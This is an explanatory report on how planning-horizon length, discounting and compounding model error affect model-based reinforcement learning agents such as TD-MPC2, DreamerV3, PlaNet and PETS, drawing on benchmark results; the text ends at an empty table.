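# How planning-horizon length affects performance in model-based reinforcement learning agents

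## What is a planning horizon, and how does it differ from the horizon of the objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The reward is a number that scores the result of an action. A model-free agent learns directly which actions earn reward. A model-based agent also learns how its surroundings respond to its actions, so it can simulate actions before taking them.

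The planning horizon is the number of steps a model-based agent simulates. It is often small, and some strong agents for controlling simulated robots look only three steps ahead in tasks that run for hundreds of steps. A separate setting usually determines how far into the future reward counts, so a short planning horizon need not make an agent short-sighted. The two settings are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both "horizon".

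### The agent's problem

Walker is a two-legged figure in the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a standard set of simulated physics tasks. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) lists 24 numbers for what the agent observes of Walker's body at each moment and six for its control of the joints. The 24 numbers are roughly the state, and the six are the action. After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a reward. Suppose the reward is close to 1 while Walker is upright and moving at walking pace, and close to 0 while it lies on the floor. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

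One step's reward is a poor guide to action, since a lunge forward may pay well now and end in a fall. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which adds up all the reward still to come and shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward three steps away keeps 97% of its weight, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37%, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the standard reason for discounting, that it keeps the sum of rewards over an endless future finite. It also advises checking whether discounting suits the problem.

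A value function, V(s), estimates the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. For Walker, it should be high in mid-stride and low once the body has tipped too far to recover, even if the immediate reward is still decent. The value of a state should equal the reward received there plus γ times the value of the next state, so after each real step the agent moves its estimate towards that sum. Researchers call this bootstrapping. When Walker falls, the estimate drops first for the state just before the fall, then, on later passes, for earlier and earlier states, until the value is already low twenty steps before the fall. The value of the current state therefore comes to reflect rewards far in the future.

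The last component is the world model, a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and usually the reward. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the task. With a model, the agent can return to the same state and try different actions as often as its computing resources allow, whereas a real robot that has fallen cannot go back to the moment before. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with the next action produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of states and rewards.

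### Planning while acting and planning while learning

In decision-time planning, an agent uses rollouts to choose its next action. In background planning, it instead trains a policy or value function on rollouts, then acts without simulating anything. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names PlaNet and MuZero as notable decision-time planners.

The usual form of decision-time planning in robot control is model predictive control (MPC). To control Walker, the agent starts from the current state and draws many candidate action sequences, each a few steps long. It runs each one through the world model and scores the resulting rollout. It then shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored well and repeats the process a few times. It executes only the first action of the plan, observes where Walker actually ends up, and plans again from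 there. With the settings that Hansen and colleagues use (512 candidates, three steps each, six rounds of refinement), one decision takes about 9,200 model predictions.

The robot discards the rest of the plan so that it can replan from each new observation. The observation replaces the model's predicted state with the true state, so prediction errors build up only within a single rollout, not across the whole episode. The window of simulated steps moves forward with the robot, which is why control engineers also call it a receding horizon.

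Dreamer is the best-known background planner. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3. Its policy network learns from trajectories that the world model generates, starting from states the agent has visited. When Dreamer acts, it samples from that policy with no lookahead. The length of its rollouts (the imagination horizon) therefore affects what the policy learns but not how much computation each decision takes.

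Neither decision-time planning nor background planning has clearly displaced the other. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared them in domains that require fast responses. Classical decision-time planning did worse than classical background planning, but modern decision-time planning did as well as or better than modern background planning, both when the agent learned a task from scratch and when it had to transfer what it had learned.

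Definitions of model-based reinforcement learning also differ. Moerland and colleagues use the term only for agents that use a model and also store a learned policy or value function. This would exclude PlaNet, which plans over a learned model but stores neither. *HaM-World* (2026), like most of the literature on world models, includes PlaNet.

### Four lengths that share a name

In papers on these agents the word "horizon" can refer to any of four quantities.

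One meaning of "horizon" is the length of the task. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* uses "the problem's horizon" for the number of stages over which the agent is evaluated. In the Walker task, for example, an episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps. Hansen and colleagues treat each episode as a fixed-length part of an endless task, and it does not end early if Walker falls over.

Another is the planning horizon, H, the number of steps in a rollout.

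Another relevant length is the number of consecutive steps over which developers train the world model. It can matter a great deal, because a model trained only on one-step predictions may drift badly when it has to predict from its own output. Moerland and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to unroll the model for several steps during training and penalise its error against the real outcome at each step. Hansen and colleagues do this over three steps, the same number that their agent later plans. Dreamer's training sequences are much longer than its rollouts, but the model receives the real observation at every step of training, so a 64-step sequence teaches it to carry information in memory over that span rather than to predict 64 steps without observations.

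The fourth is the objective horizon, which the discount factor γ sets. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so an agent with γ = 0.99 gives the future as much total weight as 100 undiscounted steps would carry. Later rewards still count, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. Developers can also use a fixed time limit T with no discount, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes as a way to avoid discounting's bias towards early reward. Nothing is lost if T covers the whole task, but if T is much shorter, reward after the limit has no weight.

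All of these lengths are counted in steps, but a step can mean different things in different papers. DMControl agents commonly hold each action for two simulator steps, which is called action repeat. A Walker episode of 1,000 simulator steps then contains 500 decisions, and a three-step plan covers six simulator steps, far less than one stride. The table below gives the lengths for two agents on DMControl. The TD-MPC2 figures come from Hansen and colleagues, and the DreamerV3 figures come from *Mind Dreamer* (2026), which uses DreamerV3 with its default settings as a baseline.

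| Length, in decisions (simulator steps in brackets) | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 500 (1,000) | 500 (1,000) |
| Planning or imagination horizon | 3 (6) | 15 (30) |
| Sequence for training the world model | 3 (6) | 64 (128) |
| Objective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | 100 (200) | 333 (about 670) |

Hansen and colleagues set TD-MPC2's objective horizon with a rule of thumb that does not use the planning horizon H. They choose γ so that 1/(1−γ) equals one fifth of the episode length, and keep the result between 20 and 200 decisions.

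Terminology varies from paper to paper. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) lists an "imagination length" of 15 and a "value horizon" of 333 in the same table of settings. *POMRL* (2022) uses "effective planning horizon" for 1/(1−γ), which involves no simulated steps. It uses this name because it studies agents that solve an estimated model completely, and asks which γ they should plan with when the estimate rests on few samples. The best γ for planning is smaller than the one used to judge the agent, and it rises as data accumulate. A statement such as "shorter planning horizons work better with poor models" may therefore be about γ or about H, the number of simulated steps, and a reader has to check the equations to find out which.

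### The H-step score

An agent that plans H steps ahead and also has a value function can give each candidate rollout this score:

score = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

The first H terms are the discounted rewards that the world model predicts along the rollout. The final term is the terminal value. V(s_H) estimates the total discounted reward that would follow from the state where the rollout stops, and the factor γ^H discounts that estimate back to the start of the rollout. *HaM-World* writes the score in this form. Hansen and colleagues use a value function that also takes the last action as an input, which changes little.

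Without a terminal value, the score consists only of H predicted rewards. The planning horizon and the objective horizon then coincide, or nearly so, because reward after step H has no influence on the choice. Hansen and colleagues point out that plain MPC of this sort finds plans that are only locally optimal in time and are unlikely to solve the full problem. In Walker, for example, a reckless lean forward may raise the reward for the next three steps but cause a fall at step twenty. A score based on three predicted rewards misses the fall. Adding a terminal value can account for it, provided that V has learned from earlier falls to assign a low value to a body tilted that far.

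In the idealised case where the environment is deterministic, the world model is exact, and V is the true value under the best possible policy, H does not affect the quality of decisions. V(s₀) then equals the largest achievable r₀ + γ·V(s₁). Substituting the same expression for V(s₁) gives the two-step score, and substituting again gives the three-step score. Every H therefore leads to the same best return, so an agent with H = 1 acts as well as one with H = 100. Rollout length affects the quality of decisions only because real value functions and models contain errors.

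The planning horizon H trades errors in the value function against errors in the model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound showing that, compared with acting greedily on the value function, an H-step lookahead reduces the contribution of value error by a factor of at least γ^(H−1) but adds error from the model. Longer rollouts therefore help when the value function is less accurate than the model, which, according to the paper, is likely when data are scarce. I would not rely on the bound for numerical predictions, though.

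At H = 3 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed factor is 0.98, a 2% improvement, but the same paper reports large gains in sample efficiency from lookahead in its experiments.

### How much of the return lies beyond the rollout

Suppose Walker strides steadily and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The whole return is 1/(1−γ). The terminal term, which covers the rewards from step H onwards, is γ^H/(1−γ), a formula that also appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The terminal term is therefore a fraction γ^H of the whole return.

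For TD-MPC2 on Walker, with H = 3 and γ = 0.99, this share is 0.99³, or 97%, and the three simulated steps account for the other 3%. For DreamerV3, with 15 imagined steps and γ = 0.997, it is about 96%. (Hafner and colleagues give a prediction horizon of 16 in their text, but their formula places the value estimate at the sixteenth state, which leaves 15 imagined rewards.) Dreamer also blends value estimates into its target at every imagined step, so the simulated rewards count for slightly less than the remaining 4%. Although DreamerV3 simulates five times as many steps as TD-MPC2, the two shares are nearly equal because DreamerV3's larger γ gives more weight to distant rewards.

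An agent relying on simulation alone would need far longer rollouts to cover the horizon of the objective. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that contains all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. To cover 95% of that weight, an agent would have to simulate 299 steps at γ = 0.99 and 998 steps, about twice the length of a Walker episode, at γ = 0.997.

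The 97% figure assumes constant reward. In a task that gives reward only on success, the terminal value's share of the score can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The choice between actions also depends on how much the plans' scores differ, not on what makes up each score. If every candidate plan leaves Walker in much the same posture after three steps, the terminal values nearly cancel and the rewards from those steps, the other 3%, determine the choice. If the plans end in different postures, the choice depends mostly on the value function.

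Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) illustrate that second situation in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to steer around an obstacle to reach a goal, and the left and right routes look equally good within the planning horizon. A puddle that would lower the return lies further along the right-hand route, beyond the last simulated step. The planner still goes left because the learned value at the end of each rollout reflects the puddle. An agent that simulates only a few steps can therefore pursue a distant goal and avoid a distant hazard, but how well it does so depends on the experience used to train its value function.

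Lowering γ, by contrast, changes which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later. The immediate reward is worth more if γ is below 0.5, and the delayed reward is worth more if it is above 0.5. A perfect model and unlimited simulation would not change this, because more planning makes the agent better at pursuing whatever objective γ defines, even a short-sighted one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the preferred branch changes at γ = 0.5, and another in which one branch is better at very small and very large γ and the other is better in between.

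One question is how much performance an agent loses when it simulates only a few steps but still counts distant reward through its value function. A separate question is how much it loses when distant reward no longer counts. A high score at H = 3 and γ = 0.99 is evidence only about the effect of short rollouts.

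## Why do a model's prediction errors grow along a rollout?

A world model learns from real experience, but only the first prediction in a rollout starts from a real state. Each later prediction starts from the previous one, including its error. Suppose the model slightly underestimates how far Walker's torso leans. The next prediction then starts from a more upright body, which would topple more slowly, so the predicted Walker drifts further from the real one even if the model makes no new mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

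### How the error builds up

If a real Walker and a simulated one start in the same state and take the same actions, e(t) is the distance between the real state and the predicted state after t steps. The derivation assumes that, given the correct state, the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most ε. It also assumes that the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that if the same action is applied to two states a distance d apart, the resulting states are at most L·d apart after one step.

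After t steps, the predicted state is e(t) away from the real one. Even a perfect model could turn that gap into one of L·e(t), because it would start from the wrong state. The learned model adds an error of its own, up to ε. Therefore

e(t+1) ≤ ε + L·e(t)

The rollout starts from the true state, so e(0) = 0 and e(1) ≤ ε. The next step gives e(2) ≤ ε + L·ε, and another gives e(3) ≤ ε + L·ε + L²·ε. Each one-step error can grow by a factor L at every later step, so after H steps

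e(H) ≤ ε·(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L = 1 the sum is simply H·ε.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for environments with random outcomes as well. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and true probability distributions, which is roughly the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the true ones. They also showed that L can be the stretch factor of the true dynamics or of the learned model, whichever is smaller.

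The table gives the bound for a one-step error of ε = 0.01.

| Stretch factor L | H = 3 | H = 15 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.079 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.033 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

Over three steps the stretch factor hardly matters, and the bound is about three times the one-step error in every row. By 50 steps the largest bound is more than 100 times the smallest. With L = 0.9 the error can never exceed ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, because at that size the old error shrinks by as much in each step as the new error can add.

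When L is above 1, a more accurate model adds surprisingly few usable steps to a rollout. Suppose an agent can tolerate a state error of 0.5. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound stays within that limit for 18 steps. A model ten times as accurate extends this to 41 steps. With L = 1, the same improvement extends it from 50 steps to 500.

Asadi and colleagues also bounded the error that state errors cause in value estimates. If a state error of d changes the reward by at most K·d, and a fixed policy is evaluated entirely inside the model with an endless rollout, the error in the estimated value is at most γ·K·ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)), provided γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 9 for L = 0.9 and 99 for L = 1. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100, so an error of 99 would make the estimate worthless. At L = 1.1, γL is above 1 and the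 bound no longer applies.

Much of this growth comes from adding up rewards along the rollout. At L = 1, state errors of up to ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on sum to about ε·H²/2 over H steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this horizon-squared growth as a major problem for learned models, and MBPO, an agent covered later, keeps its rollouts short because of a similar bound. The survey also describes a remedy that follows from Asadi and colleagues' result, forcing the learned model to be smooth so that its own L stays small. But too much smoothing increases ε. For example, if the true dynamics stretch a gap d between two states to 1.1·d and the model shrinks it to 0.9·d, the model must be wrong by at least 0.1·d on one of the two states.

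### Why the bound is a worst case

Asadi and colleagues show that errors can reach the bound exactly in some deterministic, linear systems. But this is unlikely, because every new error has to be of full size and point in the direction that the dynamics stretch most. In practice, errors vary in size and partly cancel.

L is also the largest stretch anywhere in the state space, so a single location can determine it. Asadi and colleagues give the example of an agent moving on a small grid. If the agent makes the same move from two neighbouring cells, it usually ends up in neighbouring cells again. But an obstacle can block only one of the two moves, leaving the resulting positions two cells apart, so L is 2. By the formula, an error of 0.01 cells could then reach 328 cells after 15 steps, many times the width of the grid.

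The bound can also be too optimistic, because its ε has to cover every state and action, but developers can only estimate ε from data the agent has collected. *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes how a model's errors carry the rollout into states missing from the training data, where its predictions are worse, so the rollout moves even further from the data.

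Planning adds to this problem because the search favours action sequences that score well, even if they do so only because the model is wrong about them. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) found this problem with a simulated robot arm that had to push an object. Wang could read the object's position from the model's internal state to within a centimetre, yet the planner never exceeded the roughly 7% success rate that occurs by default. Wang attributes this to the search exploiting the model in unfamiliar states.

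### What measurements show

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) tests these ideas systematically on artificial linear systems with three state variables and one action. The researchers could set each system's long-run growth factor, ρ, by hand, so that disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. They trained neural networks on 100 recorded trajectories to predict a single step, then rolled the networks out on 100 new ones.

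The system's own dynamics mattered most. When ρ was well below 1, the error quickly settled at a steady level, and systems with ρ below about 0.25 all gave similar results. Accuracy fell sharply as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the rollouts diverged so fast that the team could not plot them. The steady level is evidence that the bound is cautious. A system of this kind can stretch some differences for a step or two even when ρ is below 1, so its L may exceed 1 while the measured error stays flat.

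Other factors affected growth less. Random noise in the system raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 variables to 81 made little difference as long as the team kept the strength of the dynamics fixed. Network depth, layer size and the amount of training data had minimal effect, and the best type of model varied between simulated robots. I would be cautious about the finding on network size, because the team redrew the effect of the actions at random for every trajectory. No network could learn that effect, and removing it cut the error by a factor of about 100, so this unlearnable error may partly explain why bigger networks did not help.

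Lambert and colleagues also used recordings from real robots. For a 27-gram quadrotor, predictions were clearly more accurate at a lower control frequency, where each step covers more time. With longer steps, a model uses its own output as input fewer times over the same flight time, which is one benefit of holding each action for several simulator steps.

A flat error curve can be misleading. Lambert and colleagues report that errors usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. They also tested a "model" that always predicts a state of zero. Its error was low in stable systems, which tend to return towards zero, but it ignores the actions, so it cannot help an agent choose between them.

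*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between four model designs trained on the same randomly collected episodes: the recurrent network from DreamerV3, a transformer, a diffusion model and MoSim, which learns equations of motion. Each model received ten real steps and then predicted the next 90 without further observations. The tests involved no reward.

MoSim's error started low and then grew exponentially, while the other three had much flatter error curves. Li and colleagues suggest that MoSim has little ability to correct its errors because it predicts each state from the previous one alone, whereas the others' predictions gradually shift from the particular trajectory toward the system's general behavior. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the growth curves cover only three tasks.

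MoSim was nevertheless the most accurate of the four on several tasks over the full 90 steps. For a rotating rigid body, its mean squared error was about 0.0000001, against 0.08 for DreamerV3's network. On the Atari game Pong, where the state can change abruptly, MoSim was the least accurate, with an error of 2,684 against 333 for the diffusion model. A model whose error grows exponentially can still be more accurate for a long time if its starting error is tiny, which is consistent with the bound depending on both ε and L.

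### A diagnosis of DreamerV3's long rollouts

Besides amplification, a rollout may also go wrong because the model lacks information about something that only matters later. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (July 2026), using a DreamerV3 agent trained to make Walker walk. The agent performed well, with a reward of about 955 out of a possible 1,000.

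Their measure uses the height and vertical speed of Walker's body. At each step, they extrapolate the motion at constant speed and take the squared difference between that extrapolation and the next state in the rollout. A real walking body changes speed whenever a foot strikes the floor. They averaged the measure over 20 real and 20 simulated rollouts at each of two lengths, 16 and 64 steps. The model received five real observations at the start of each simulated rollout and predicted the rest without further observations.

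The simulated rollouts scored about 180 times as high as the real ones at 16 steps and about 30 times as high at 64 steps. The ratio fell because most of the model's departure from constant speed came in the first step or two. The simulated motion then became smooth, so a longer rollout averaged the early jolt over more steps, while the real motion kept showing a spike at each footfall. The lower ratio therefore does not mean that the model was better at long range. These ratios are also not error-growth figures like those in the table above, because the measure does not compare a predicted state with the real state at the same moment.

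The more informative test varied the friction of the floor across 13 settings, from a tenth of its normal value to 1.7 times normal. In the real simulator, the agent's gait collapsed at low friction, and reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. Over 64 steps, the measure rose at low friction in real rollouts but stayed flat in the model's rollouts, even when the model was trained on the whole range of friction. Over 16 steps, it stayed flat in both real and model rollouts, because a slipping foot takes several strides to show its effect.

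A 15-step rollout may therefore look fine partly because it ends before the missing physics matters. But a simpler explanation for the flat result is that five observations cover less than one stride and may contain too little information about the floor for any model to infer its friction. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that their evidence covers only one task, one family of models and vertical motion.

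They also retrained the agent with an imagination horizon of 64 instead of 15. Training was unstable, and the agent reached a reward of only about 400. They make no causal claim, since long rollouts can disrupt Dreamer's training in several ways.

### When a wrong state still gives the right reward

Errors in the predicted state affect an agent only through the rewards and values it computes from that state. Walker's reward depends on its posture and speed, so a rollout could misplace the body by several metres along the track without changing the reward. A small error in the height of a foot can matter far more, because it can change whether the foot touches the floor.

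Most of the agents in this report predict a latent state, a list of numbers that the network learns to use as a summary of its observations. These numbers have no physical units, and the reward predictor may ignore some of them. Errors in the ignored numbers do not change the predicted reward. An error of 0.5 can therefore be negligible in one model's latent state and large enough to ruin planning in another's.

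A planner only needs to rank its candidate plans correctly. Wang tested V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot world model from Meta, on 40 recorded episodes of real robot motion. Its median error after one step was 0.63, while the real latent state moved only 0.68 between steps, so its predictions were only slightly better than assuming that nothing changes. In a check on a sample robot-arm scene, however, the true action still got a better planning score from the model than random actions did. This is weak evidence, but it shows how a model can predict poorly and still rank actions usefully.

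*World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) reports a similar case from a simulated oscillator. In one training run, a model's predicted spread of outcomes stopped being finite within 1,000 steps of free running, yet a planner that used the model remained competitive. Frequent replanning helps too, since a planner that looks six steps ahead, as *HaM-World* points out, never needs its model to be accurate at step 20. (Good one-step accuracy does not guarantee good planning either, as the next section explains.)

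### What multi-step training changes

Whether multi-step training reduces compounding error depends on what the model can represent. For example, suppose a quantity shrinks by 5% per step, apart from random disturbances, and is measured by a noisy sensor, so that only 80% of the variance in the readings comes from the quantity itself. The best one-step forecast multiplies the current reading by 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Repeating that forecast ten times loses most of the signal, because it leaves only 0.76¹⁰, or 6%, of the reading, while the best direct forecast for ten steps ahead keeps 0.95¹⁰ × 0.8, or 48%.

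Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off for linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. They compared an ordinary one-step model, a one-step model trained on its multi-step error, and a set of separate predictors, one for each step ahead. When the observations reveal the full state, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest error given plenty of data. The separate predictors have more parameters to estimate, and the number of parameters rises with the horizon. When the observations reveal only part of the state, as with the noisy sensor, the separate predictors can be much more accurate. These trade-offs carried over to control. With the full state observed, a model trained on one-step error often achieved a lower control cost than the same model trained on multi-step error.

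Their proofs cover only linear systems. But a learned latent state seldom captures everything relevant to predicting the future, so agents such as TD-MPC2 are probably closer to the case where multi-step training helps. The usual objection to such training is that the multi-step error is hard to minimise, even over short horizons. *Stable Motion Primitives* reports that researchers have held this view, but it minimises the error with the standard method for training recurrent networks.

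A more radical option is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines a model that takes a state and a sequence of actions and directly predicts the state after the last action. Errors then cannot compound, but the model has to learn about entire action sequences, which far outnumber single actions.

### Does planning stop paying where prediction fails?

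Wang tested whether the best planning horizon equals the number of steps a model can predict ahead, using Acrobot, a standard control task in which a motor at the middle joint of a two-link pendulum has to swing it upright. The motion is chaotic, so small differences grow quickly. Wang trained two kinds of world model, one with the pendulum's left-right symmetry built in and one without, and used the rate at which small differences grew in each model to estimate how many steps ahead it could predict.

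The estimated predictable distance was 82 steps for the symmetric model and 156 for the other. Planning worked best at about half that distance, 41 and 78 steps respectively. With the symmetric model, the swing-up succeeded in 67% of attempts at 41 steps and in none at 164 steps or more. Planning at 82 steps instead of 41 lowered the return only slightly, from −264 to −282.

Wang cautions that the study used three training runs, and that an earlier run had wrongly suggested that the best depth equals the predictable distance because it tested too few depths. Wang also tried to show that the estimate can replace tuning, but calls the result inconclusive because a planner with a tuned, shorter horizon did better. The figure of one half is also uncertain because the depths reported for the symmetric model (41, 82 and 164) double each time, so the true optimum could be some way from 41. The estimate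 also depends on how much error one accepts. At Wang's tolerance of 0.3, the measured distance was 93% of the estimate, but at a tolerance of 0.01 it was only 42%.

Results from *HaM-World* also suggest that an intermediate horizon works best. With the trained model frozen, its planner did best at between 6 and 14 steps on four tasks. At 20 steps, it performed 9% to 86% worse than at the default of six on three of the four tasks. Neither experiment proves that model error is the cause, because longer plans are also harder to search with the same number of candidates. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator can separate the two effects, as *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) and other studies do.

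TD-MPC2 models often lose accuracy within the first few steps. Wang ran 84 of the publicly released models forward, each with its own policy's actions, until the error passed 20%. In 42 of them, small differences tended to grow, but 25 of those passed 20% within three steps because their one-step error ε was already close to it. Another 29 passed 20% even though differences did not tend to grow. About two-thirds of the models therefore lost accuracy mainly because of ε, and the growth of differences, L, played little part. Wang devised this grouping after seeing the data, so it describes the results but does not confirm a prediction.

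Wang also ran a TD-MPC2 agent that replanned only every few steps and relied on its model in between. Its return fell as soon as it skipped every second observation, although the estimated predictable distance was five to six steps. The agent evidently needed predictions accurate to within about 5%, and its predictions stayed that accurate for only one or two steps.

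## How far should an agent look ahead when it has no value function?

Without a value function, the planning horizon H also sets the objective horizon, so a fall one step after the rollout ends doesn't affect the plan's score. A longer horizon includes more of the future, but the outcomes of longer plans are harder to predict, and good plans are harder to find because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. In most experiments, performance rises with H up to a point and then falls. The rise is well supported, but the fall is much less regular, and some of it comes from how researchers set up their tests.

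### Two ways to search for a plan

The simplest planner is random shooting. The agent draws a fixed number of action sequences uniformly at random, runs each one through the world model and adds up the predicted rewards (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019, *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). It then follows the usual MPC routine with the best sequence.

Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure from OpenAI Gym that is similar to DMControl's Walker, shows the weakness clearly. It has six motors, so a 30-step plan consists of 180 numbers. Most random plans make the legs twitch, and the best of a thousand would probably still produce a poor stride.

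The cross-entropy method uses the good draws to guide later ones:

1. For every number in the plan, the planner starts with a bell curve centred on zero.
2. It draws several hundred plans from these curves and scores each with a rollout.
3. It keeps the best tenth or so, which researchers call the elites.
4. It moves the centre of each curve to the elites' average and sets the width to their spread.
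5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and executes the start of the resulting plan.

Wang and colleagues ran both methods with an oracle model, which is the true simulator and so makes no errors, and with PETS, a learned model made of several neural networks that each predict a range of outcomes. The table gives average returns on three of their harder tasks. Ant is a four-legged robot and SlimHumanoid is a human-shaped one.

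| Task | Simulator, cross-entropy | Simulator, random shooting | PETS, cross-entropy | PETS, random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12,115 | 2,709 | 1,166 | 1,852 |
| Walker2D | 7,720 | −1,641 | 260 | 313 |
| SlimHumanoid | 45,980 | 8,074 | 1,472 | 2,055 |

With the simulator, the cross-entropy method won by a wide margin, but with the learned model it did no better than random shooting, and on Ant it did worse. Wang and colleagues conclude from the learned-model results that complex tasks need a more general planner. The simulator results suggest another explanation, because the same method worked very well when plans were scored correctly. A stronger search may be better at finding plans that the learned model scores too highly. The comparison is imperfect because the team tuned each planner separately, and on Walker2D and SlimHumanoid the gaps between the two PETS planners are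 smaller than the variation between runs.

### PlaNet

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which applies this kind of planning to camera images. PlaNet's latent state has a deterministic part that carries information forward and a random part that lets the model represent several possible futures. Models with only one of these parts performed worse. Because another network predicts the reward from the latent state, PlaNet can plan without generating images. It rolls the latent state forward and adds up the predicted rewards, with no terminal value.

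The planner uses the cross-entropy method with a horizon of 12 actions, 1,000 candidates, 100 elites and ten rounds. Each decision takes 120,000 model predictions, about 13 times as many as TD-MPC2 makes. After each new observation, the planner resets its Gaussian sampling distributions to their starting width so that it does not get stuck refining an old plan.

PlaNet plans 12 actions ahead, but it repeats each action, so the plan covers more than 12 simulator steps. On Walker it holds each action for two steps, so a plan covers 24. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart it holds each action for eight, so a plan covers 96. Holding actions longer extends the plan's reach without adding variables to the search, but it makes control coarser.

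Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues also tested planner settings on a running robot, using the true simulator instead of the learned model. More candidates, more rounds and replanning at every step tended to improve performance. With the learned model, PlaNet came close to strong model-free agents on several DMControl tasks after far fewer episodes. A short plan can do well on such tasks when reward arrives at nearly every step. A body that runs well for the next 24 steps is usually in a good position to keep running, so ignoring later steps does little harm.

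### The planning horizon dilemma

The most cited evidence on horizon length comes from a 2019 benchmark in which Wang and colleagues compared 11 model-based and four model-free algorithms on 18 tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a simulated humanoid. They trained each algorithm for 200,000 steps with four random seeds. They found that a longer horizon often lowers performance, even though it gives a fuller estimate of the reward, and they call this the planning horizon dilemma.

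Wang and colleagues fixed the number of candidate plans and varied the horizon up to 100 steps. Horizons of 20 to 40 steps, or 2% to 4% of a 1,000-step episode, worked best with both true and learned dynamics. Since performance fell at longer horizons even with the true simulator, compounding model error cannot be the only cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the search, because the same number of candidates has to cover a much larger space as the horizon grows.

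The evidence for this headline result is narrower than it sounds. The plotted comparison covers two tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah (a running robot with two legs), and only one of its six curves uses a learned model. An appendix reports a fuller test of a learned model on HalfCheetah, with eight horizons and ten candidate counts from 100 to 1,000. The test used ordinary and pre-processed observations in separate runs. The table averages returns over the ten candidate counts.

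| Planning horizon | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observations | 1,515 | 1,624 | 1,881 | 1,359 | 1,252 | 1,732 | 1,644 | 1,779 |
| Pre-processed observations | 1,558 | 3,857 | 3,482 | 3,457 | 2,831 | 2,905 | 2,871 | 3,116 |

With pre-processed observations, return rose and then fell as the horizon grew, as expected. Ten steps were far too few, 20 were best, and horizons of 50 or more lowered return by about a fifth to a quarter from that peak. With ordinary observations, this pattern hardly appeared. Average return was highest at 30 steps, but 80 steps came within 6% of it, and individual results at 30 steps ranged from 675 to 3,629 depending on the number of candidates. Changing the observations affected return more than any change of horizon beyond 20 steps.

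The grid also gives little evidence that too few candidates caused the drop, since the return at 80 steps did not improve steadily between 100 and 1,000 candidates. Too few candidates could still be the cause, because a tenfold increase is tiny compared with the growth of the search space from 20 steps to 80. But searching ten times as many candidates would not have fixed the long plans.

### When the longest plans win

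The benchmark's appendices contain exceptions to the 20-to-40 rule. For PETS on Walker2D and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, a horizon of 100 worked best. That was the longest horizon tried in tuning, so an even longer one might work better. The best PETS agents on HalfCheetah also planned 100 steps ahead, and each took about 15 hours to train, compared with the usual five for this version of PETS.

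Falling may explain the cases of Walker2D and Hopper. Both robots topple easily, and the movements that lead to a fall can begin long before it. The effect is strongest under early termination, a common rule that ends the episode as soon as the robot falls. The robot then loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. Wang and colleagues tested this with the cross-entropy method and the true simulator, so there was no model error.

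| Task | No early termination | Early termination, usual horizon | Early termination, horizon of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
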